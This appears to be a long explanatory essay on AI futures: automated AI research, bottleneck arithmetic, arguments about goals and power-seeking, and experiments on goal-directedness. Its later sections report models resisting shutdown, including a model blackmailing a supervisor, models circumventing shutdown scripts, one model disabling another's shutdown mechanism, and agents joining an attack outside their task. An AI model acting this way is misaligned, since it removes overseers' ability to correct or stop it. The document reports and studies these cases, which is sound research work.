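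The AI Futures Project answers that the number of experiments needed depends on how much a system learns from each. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or 20 hours at the wheel. If AI could learn from few examples as well as people do, or better, the slow cycle of testing and improvement would shorten. The group also points out that ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a capable enough system might extract a great deal of social knowledge. The driving comparison is a little unfair, because a 17-year-old has already spent years learning how objects and people move, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades.

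Better reasoning can also improve experimental science without speeding up any single experiment. If one drug in ten succeeds in trials, and AI helped chemists choose candidates so that one in five did, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, though each trial would still take years. Fields with large datasets, or simulations accurate enough to replace some experiments, should benefit sooner because an AI system can check many of its ideas against them.

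De Neufville doubted that language models could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge until they solved important open problems in mathematics. Those results make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what people already know. They are weak evidence about how fast AI can learn things that nobody has yet observed, because that depends on laboratories, patients and the weather as well as on the quality of its reasoning.

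## Does AI that helps build AI remove the limits?

Unlike medical research, AI research happens mostly on computers, so AI companies may be able to automate it sooner and use each new model to help build the next. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds more capable AI, which is then better at building AI. If this loop could run without people, evidence about what AI can't do today would soon be out of date.

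The AI Futures Project regards this as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 it expected the loop to start within two to ten years. It argued that the slow adoption seen in hospitals and courts would not hold back AI laboratories, which face little regulation and are skilled at using AI. A laboratory with superintelligent AI could then use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

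Narayanan and Kapoor think real-world data and deployment would still set the pace of change, however fast AI's methods improved. They expect AI's share of AI research to grow gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that the growth would be gradual, but points out that an exponential curve can be very steep without any sudden jumps. Narayanan accepts, however, that self-improving AI could make his and Kapoor's framework wrong.

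Observers also disagree about what the current use of AI in AI research means. Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some see it as a step towards full automation and others as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already used.

### The bottleneck formula

Amdahl's law, which Branwen used to argue that agents would displace tools, has an exact form. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

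1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here 1 − p is the time taken by the work that AI doesn't speed up, and p/s is the time taken by the rest. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
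| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Automating the last few per cent of a laboratory's work makes a large difference. Going from 90% to 99% raises the formula's maximum from 10 to 100, and the maximum disappears only when the laboratory no longer needs people for any of the work.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that improves computer programs, made an important part of the Gemini software 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only about 1%, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). These figures imply that the part took up roughly 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%.

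The formula assumes that researchers keep working the same way. In practice they can rearrange the work around a slow step, perhaps by replacing some human reviews with automatic tests or by running several projects at once.

Researchers can change how they use computing power. Suppose they spend 30% of a project's time writing code, 50% running experiments on chips and 20% deciding what to try. AI that wrote the code 100 times faster would make the project only 1.4 times faster, because the experiments would take as long as before. If better choices also let the researchers run half as many experiments, the project would be 2.2 times faster. More chips would help too, but companies have to wait for manufacturers to supply them and often take years to build data centres.

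The formula also doesn't cover repeated improvement. Suppose AI's research ability first doubles in 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling requires the same amount of work, the second takes six months and the third takes three. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. But if each doubling requires three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows.

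Genewein and colleagues accept that recursive self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth. They add that in finite systems, obstacles normally slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research, and AI could far surpass people before it does.

### What Google has measured

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. By then AI was writing more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI input had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself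 Yet...* that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. According to Faisal's summary, he said AI's help in building its successors was a major reason for recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. But the interview included no figure for how much AI had helped, and "recursive self-improvement" was the newspaper's phrase. On a podcast earlier that month, Kavukcuoglu had said that AI agents controlled only a small part of the computing power used to train the next Gemini models, and that people still decided the direction.

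The two accounts are compatible. AI could help engineers release more versions of a model without making the best model improve any faster, and the October code figures cover a period that ended before the releases began. The October report is stronger evidence because Google based it on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave none and spoke when investors were worried about the company's spending on AI.

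The 88% is a share of code changes, not of time, so it can't be put into the bottleneck formula. Doing so would give a maximum speed-up of 1/0.88, or about 1.14 times, on the assumption that AI had automated only 12% of the work. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, explains that Google counted a change as fully autonomous if a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. A change that took three short messages would therefore be part of the 88%, even if it saved an engineer a whole day.

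Suppose 100 changes used to take an engineer ten hours each. AI now makes 12 of them alone, and the other 88 take the engineer one hour each. The engineer's total time falls from 1,000 hours to 88, so the work is more than 11 times faster. But if checking the AI's code for those 88 changes takes as long as writing it once did, they still take 880 hours, and the work is only 1.14 times faster. Google's figure is consistent with both cases, and neither case includes the parts of AI research that don't involve writing code.

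### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it asked 130 research staff in March how much AI had increased their output, the median answer was about four times, but Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat smaller.

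If the amount of work had stayed the same, then by the formula AI would have had to speed up at least 75% of it to make the whole four times faster. That is a lot for research that involves waiting for experiments, although people can work on something else while they wait. A fourfold increase in each person's output also doesn't mean that Anthropic's models improve four times as fast, since its researchers share a limited supply of chips. Code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

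Anthropic has also tested particular parts of research.

| Task | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up code that trains a small AI model | Claude models averaged about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is |
| Find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one | Agents closed 97% of the performance gap in a combined 800 hours; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models |
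| Suggest a next step where a researcher had taken a detour | The best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | In a separate set where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time |

In the supervision test, the gap was between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, the agents' method would have reached 79.4 and the researchers' method 64.6. The result is impressive, but the agents could measure their progress against a fixed score, and a researcher choosing a new subject has no such score. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. A Claude model judged the next-step test, so it may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own.

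### Whether AI research mostly needs new ideas

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not slow automation much. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that work. Ideas as big as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such ideas are a better measure of progress than the amount of research. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but the transformer has dominated for most of the last decade. They cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. Automated researchers could make this worse if they mostly produced variations on popular methods.

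The evidence on past efficiency gains favours Anthropic. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the steady fall in the computing power needed for a given result to many small changes. Automation could therefore speed up progress for some time without another invention like the transformer. But it might not get past a barrier that requires a new central idea. Anthropic accepts that such a barrier is possible, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

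### From automated research to general superintelligence

Even a fully automated laboratory might mainly produce AI that is superhuman at AI research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, May 2026) argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Code is an exception because the text is itself the work. The available text on raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group is mostly description and advice. Reed compares learning from it to training the game-playing program AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

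The AI Futures Project expects future AI to learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that this doesn't help if no relevant examples exist. He doubts that simulations could supply them, because a product's success depends on preferences that customers reveal only when they choose. He argues that an isolated laboratory would keep improving its scores on its own tests and mistake this for general ability. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems.

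Reed's argument is convincing for selling products or winning elections, but it applies much less to mathematics, where proof checkers provide reliable feedback without any customers. AI companies can also learn from how people use their current models. That would reduce the delay Reed expects, though others would still own many valuable records, such as a manufacturer's production data. AI that was superhuman only at programming and hacking could be very dangerous without being generally superintelligent. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years.

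### How soon informed people expect it

Some industry leaders think the decisive change has already begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to the Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers.

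The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position that November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. AI research resembles mathematics in some ways, since a program can quickly measure whether new training code runs faster. But finding out whether a whole new model is better can take months and a lot of computing power.

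The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. The gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates the two men's disagreement, because they were forecasting somewhat different things. Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, a little over two years away.

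### The people left in the loop

When AI helps build AI, the people who slow the process down are also the ones who can keep it under control. If AI did 90% of the work 100 times faster, the 10% left to people would take up about 92% of the new total time. Making the AI even faster would help little, but handing the rest of the work to equally fast AI would make the whole process 100 times faster than it was originally. Companies would therefore have the strongest reason to remove human checks when AI was already doing nearly everything else.

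Anthropic warns that misalignment, which it says is rare in today's models, could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. Kavukcuoglu says Google will never completely give up human oversight. Competition will make that promise harder to keep. Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, has posted a joint statement on his website about the pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. His copy also says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

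On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a compulsory delay. According to 虎嗅网, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, however fast the AI worked, but it would not limit how much more capable each generation could be.

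## Does a capable AI need goals of its own, and would they be human-like?

An AI that took over all the work of AI research would have to finish projects that last for months. Soares and Yudkowsky think any system that could do this would behave as if it wanted something, while Christiano thinks its user could still redirect it with a new prompt. If the system kept an aim even after being given a new task, that aim would be much harder to limit, because people could not remove it by ending the task.

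### The money pump and expected utility

Decision theory offers one reason to expect stable goals. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each swap and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines whether such cases show that rational preferences must follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

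Some AI safety researchers argue that a very capable system would not keep losing things it valued, so it would come to have consistent preferences and choose whatever best satisfied them. This is known as the coherence argument.

The prediction usually relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns agents whose preferences among lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance, meet four conditions.

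| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if it would otherwise get Z in both cases |
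| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if someone can assign every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. Suppose the utilities are 10 for a beach holiday, 6 for a mountain holiday and 0 for staying at home. The agent would give up a guaranteed mountain holiday for a 70% chance of the beach and a 30% chance of staying at home, which averages 7, but not for a 50% chance of each, which averages 5.

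The theorem does not restrict what the agent cares about. It also does not involve traders or sure losses, so anyone who wants to use the money pump to justify its four conditions needs a separate argument for each.

### Objections to the coherence argument

Rohin Shah objected that people can describe any behaviour as maximising utility. If a robot twitched at random, someone could record its movements and assign a utility of 1 to each action it took and 0 to every alternative. The robot would then have maximised its utility without planning anything. To conclude that a system will pursue goals, one has to assume that its utility depends on the state of the world and not just on its own movements.

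Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, disagreed in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that inconsistent preferences do create some pressure towards goals. Other defenders say that training supplies the assumption Shah found missing. Developers score AI systems on results, so a system that keeps undoing its own work scores badly and training changes it. This repairs the argument, but the conclusion then depends on how people train AI rather than on a theorem, and different training could lead to a different outcome.

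The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more technical objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses, and he concentrates on the completeness condition. A person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because the added dollar would make a truly indifferent person prefer the egg.

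Someone with such a gap could lose money. Starting with the egg and a dollar, they might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. But they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never forces them to act against a preference if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can plan ahead.

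Preferential gaps could help people control AI. A system with a preferential gap between stopping today and stopping tomorrow would have no reason to give up even something small to delay its shutdown, yet no trader could exploit it. Thornley's rule shows that such an agent is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

A further objection is that useful work may not require much goal-directedness. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a range of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, and a better one might also control the windows. The most extreme keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Grace calls systems "weak pseudo-agents" if they make an outcome more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, a household robot might tidy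 up by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", none of which would lead it to improve itself.

Grace sees commercial reasons to build systems that would stop well short of creating the mining empire. Companies want systems that can turn an objective into a result, but harmful side effects are expensive. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways. Grace also doubts that a system with inconsistent preferences would reliably correct them. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it tried to fix this by treating oranges and pears as equal, its preferences would still be circular.

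Soares's claim about long tasks partly answers Grace, because no fixed set of rules could cover every obstacle in a months-long project. Today's coding agents find their own ways around obstacles, which puts them well beyond the tidying robot. But finding a new way to repair a program is still far from building a mining empire. Grace also thinks, like Drexler, that a short-term goal gives a system little reason to gather resources.

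### Why almost any goal might lead to power

An ordinary goal could still be dangerous if it gave an AI reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Nick Bostrom argued that a few things are useful for a very wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop people from switching it off.

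In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow replies that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him reach his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire because that would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop on the way to develop advanced technology.

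Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would probably make. He finds that the agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more options later. He finds no such general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

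However, companies train an AI for particular jobs rather than choosing its goals at random, and many of those jobs would go better with more time, money or computing power. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim that nearly every possible goal would lead an AI to seek power, but it is less informative about the goals that people are likely to give AI.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) focuses on how much power an AI would seek. He writes that money would help him pursue his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems will seek power even if getting it means permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the known examples of faulty goals fall far short of showing this. In one,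 an agent meant to open chests learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Such examples often involve very simple systems, whereas a language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since describing the right action is easier than taking it. For example, some of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside their task and then joined in.

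Thorstad's more original criticism concerns a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which seems to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay in whichever of three states it likes best. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among shutdown and the three states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. A patient agent would therefore avoid shutdown in three-quarters of cases.

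Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the room still has three, Dreamland will contain the best state in 97% of cases. By the same reasoning, designers could make nearly any agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but if it is right, we can't infer an agent's attitude to shutdown from the number of states either.

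That is a good reason not to treat the theorem as a forecast. It does not affect the simpler argument that an agent halfway through a job is usually more likely to finish if nobody switches it off. Experiments can test whether current models act on this.

### How steadily language models pursue a goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this measure:

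goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, with some error each time. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 centimetres and the model measures well enough to reach 17. If its towers average 16, halfway between the two, it scores 0.5. The researchers worked out what each model could achieve by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as estimating one block's height.

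"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved measuring and stacking simulated blocks, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only a little. These models predate the long-running agents of 2026, so the result shows that a general model can lack persistence, but not that current ones do.

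Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time. The model could therefore pursue an intermediate goal when it needed to, but objects that looked like goals also distracted it.

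AI agents have become better at keeping to a goal for longer, but *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes tests in which every agent drifted to some extent from its assigned goal when other messages pushed it towards a competing one. Agents drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt.

A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the stock-trading version with newer models. Each agent had standing instructions to maximise a fund's profits, while market news and stakeholder messages pressed it to reduce emissions. Drift was roughly the share of the budget that an agent invested against its assigned goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift.

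They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and handed its records to a newer model, which traded for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although both had resisted the same pressure when they started afresh. Some other models identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Unclear wording was part of the problem, as GPT-5-mini recovered completely only when the instructions made clear that the whole budget, including shares the fund already held, had to serve the goal.

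These agents kept to a goal because it was in their instructions, and some lost it because of other things in the text, which fits Christiano's view. But when the researchers changed the goal from profit to low emissions partway through, the GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. Each trading experiment had only ten runs, so the differences between models are less certain than the general pattern.

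### Whether models have consistent preferences

If a model had an aim of its own, its choices should follow a consistent ranking. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that larger models made fewer circular choices and that a utility function predicted their choices better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. Rankings fitted for each model and subject correctly predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average, and never less than 88.9%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models' choices between investment portfolios from 0.957 to 1.000 for transitivity, where 1 means no circular choices. But adding a third option changed how the first two compared, which violates another standard condition for consistent choice.

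*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test. Suppose a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking plus random error, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that did so only 60% of the time would fail, even though its majority choices contained no circle. Every model tested failed significantly, in a way that no single ranking with random error could explain. So a ranking can predict most of a model's choices without being the process that produces them.

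Varying answers alone do not show that a model is irrational. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that people also sometimes decide differently when they face the same choice twice.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate people's preferences, such as how much a customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function came close to matching any model's answers. This inconsistency is a practical problem for any agent that shops on someone's behalf, but it is not evidence about the models' own goals, because the questions were about what other people want.

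Consistent answers are also weak evidence of what a model will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the models' expressed preferences and their behaviour. A person can likewise rank a hundred countries consistently and never act on the ranking.

### Whether models accept shutdown

Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better result if it stays on will reliably stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, responds with a story about his dog, who picked up something disgusting and dropped it when asked. The dog would rather eat such things than leave them, but he also has preferences about how to act when asked to do something. An AI might likewise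 prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop.

Some models have nevertheless resisted being shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

He also reports a larger experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When that instruction took priority over everything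 else, Grok 4 still got round the shutdown 2% of the time.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team, examines an earlier version of the experiment. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so even looking at the shutdown program counted as noncompliance.

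| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown warning and must comply | 84% |
| Complying mattered more than any other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after they wiped it | 100% |
| Shutdown would come only after it finished the problems | 100% |

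OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of instructions, in 500 runs per condition. The team concluded that the models had been trying to finish their work and did not know which instruction took priority. The model complied just as often when it expected someone to wipe it, which is when a drive to survive should have been strongest. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The model may also have suspected a test. In a third of the cases where it failed to comply without a warning, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

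A commenter on the post thought this missed the point. The worry about instrumental convergence was that AI would treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task, not that it would have a survival instinct. On that view, the models had done what the theory predicted. The commenter argued that clear instructions removed one kind of bad behaviour, but nobody can list in a prompt every harmful thing that might help with a task. The commenter also expected the problem to grow as developers used more reinforcement learning on long tasks. One of the researchers replied that protecting a particular task is different from a general tendency to stay in operation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of the general tendency.

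The researcher is right about what the experiment shows, but a narrow motive can still be enough to cause trouble, as the critic says. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues tested a single task in which resistance did no real harm, and that most of the resistance that remained when the instruction was clear came from one model. These limits support caution about predicting catastrophe, but they are less reassuring for a company whose users write ambiguous instructions every day.

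Newer experiments complicate the explanation based on conflicting tasks. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of California, Santa Cruz. In one, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for shutting down another model with which it had previously had good interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost never schemed or sabotaged anything to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of finishing a task, but Dawn Song, whose team ran the California tests, said their prompts did not do this. Protecting another model might be an unassigned aim or an imitation of human loyalty, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

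### How current models differ from people

Ali Minai expects any generally intelligent agent to need a drive for self-preservation like an animal's. The models of 2026 can do a great deal without being much like animals.

| | People | AI agents built on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Lasts for decades, but is selective and often inaccurate | Exact access to the text of the current session; later sessions depend on saved notes |
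| Learning from experience | Continuous, often from a single event | Temporary within a session; lasting changes usually require new training |
| Drives | Hunger, pain, fear and a need for company, even with nothing to do | No bodily needs; behaviour depends on training and instructions |
| Ability | Uneven, but most adults share the same everyday skills | Can prove famous conjectures and still fail at routine office work |
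| Personality | Fairly stable | One model can take on many characters |

The differences in memory and learning affect what it would mean for a model to have a lasting goal. A bookkeeper who learns on Monday that a supplier has changed its name will still know on Friday, but an AI agent will know only if its software saved a note and supplies it again. The trading experiments showed that an agent's purpose depends on such notes too. A human trader who took over from a careless colleague would normally go back to the instructions, but some of the models carried on from the colleague's mistakes.

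AI abilities are uneven, which makes comparisons with humans misleading. An AI's success at one task is much weaker evidence that it can do another than it would be for a person, because human abilities tend to go together. We can reasonably assume that someone who proves a hard theorem can also follow a simple office procedure, but we can't assume this of an AI. The same applies to motives. A person who plans carefully for months usually cares about the result, but a model can plan carefully for whatever result its next prompt describes.

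James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argue that intelligence is plural and social, and they reject the picture of a single machine that becomes ever more intelligent on its own. MindBlog's *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) presents their argument in a summary written by ChatGPT. They say that human abilities grew through group life, then language, then institutions such as law and markets, which no individual fully understood, and that language models learned from the writing this history produced. They also cite research suggesting that reasoning models get better answers by producing something like an argument between several points of view.

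They therefore expect the next great increase in intelligence to resemble a growing city of people and AI agents, with no single mind in charge. They want safety to come from roles and procedures that check each other, as a judge, lawyers and a jury do in court. This is close to Drexler's picture of many services, except that they interact in a more human-like way. It has the same weakness, since copies of one model may share faults, whereas the members of a court have different interests. The July 2026 attack was organised by a society of sorts, formed by agents that had exchanged messages beforehand.

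If the three are right, a model may reason in human-like ways because it learned from records of human reasoning, but that would not give it human motives. A language model learned to predict text written by people who were hungry, ambitious or afraid of death, so it can produce what such a person would say. If asked whether it fears shutdown, it may describe fear convincingly because its training text contains many such descriptions. An actor can also describe fear convincingly without feeling it. Developers also train chatbots to speak in a consistent, friendly voice, and a different prompt can replace that voice with a villain's.

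A model that is only imitating human motives can still act on them. If it plays a character who would blackmail a supervisor, it may actually send the threat, whether or not it has any such motive itself. Bengio's Scientist AI is partly an attempt to stop models from learning such behaviour from human text. An AI without human motives could still be dangerous, because an agent does not need ambition or resentment to remove an obstacle to its task. Gallow also warns against assuming that a superintelligent AI would see the same downsides to an action that people do.

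Researchers can get better evidence about a model's motives by changing the situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If a model resists shutdown only when its work is unfinished, the unfinished work is a better explanation than fear. Researchers can also look inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained a separate program to read the grid-walking model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and its goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, including some that were wrong on the real grid. A wish to survive would be much harder to identify than a position on a grid, but this kind of test would not depend on the model's statements about itself.

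## Do markets and institutions hold AI's autonomy back?

The people and organisations that use an AI system decide how much it may do without asking, whatever its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be cautious, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. Where market pressure doesn't discourage carelessness, they expect regulation to do so. Driverless cars and coding agents now provide some evidence on whether these predictions are right.

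### Who pays for accidents

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in American steamboats, mining, meatpacking, clothing factories and early aviation. Customers could not judge the safety of a boiler or a tin of meat, and others bore most of the cost of a company's accidents.

Suppose a better boiler costs $1,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an explosion by one percentage point. If an explosion does $500,000 of damage, the boiler prevents an average of $5,000 of harm a year. But an owner who would lose only a $50,000 boat saves an average of $500 a year, so he does not buy it. He would buy it if the law made him pay for all the damage. Inspections and compulsory safety labels can also change his decision.

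Such laws have often come late. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, because boilers kept exploding. Making companies pay for damage also does little if the damage exceeds everything they own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a very powerful company could do catastrophic harm before it went out of business. They imagine one AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale. They propose stopping any company from gaining that much control.

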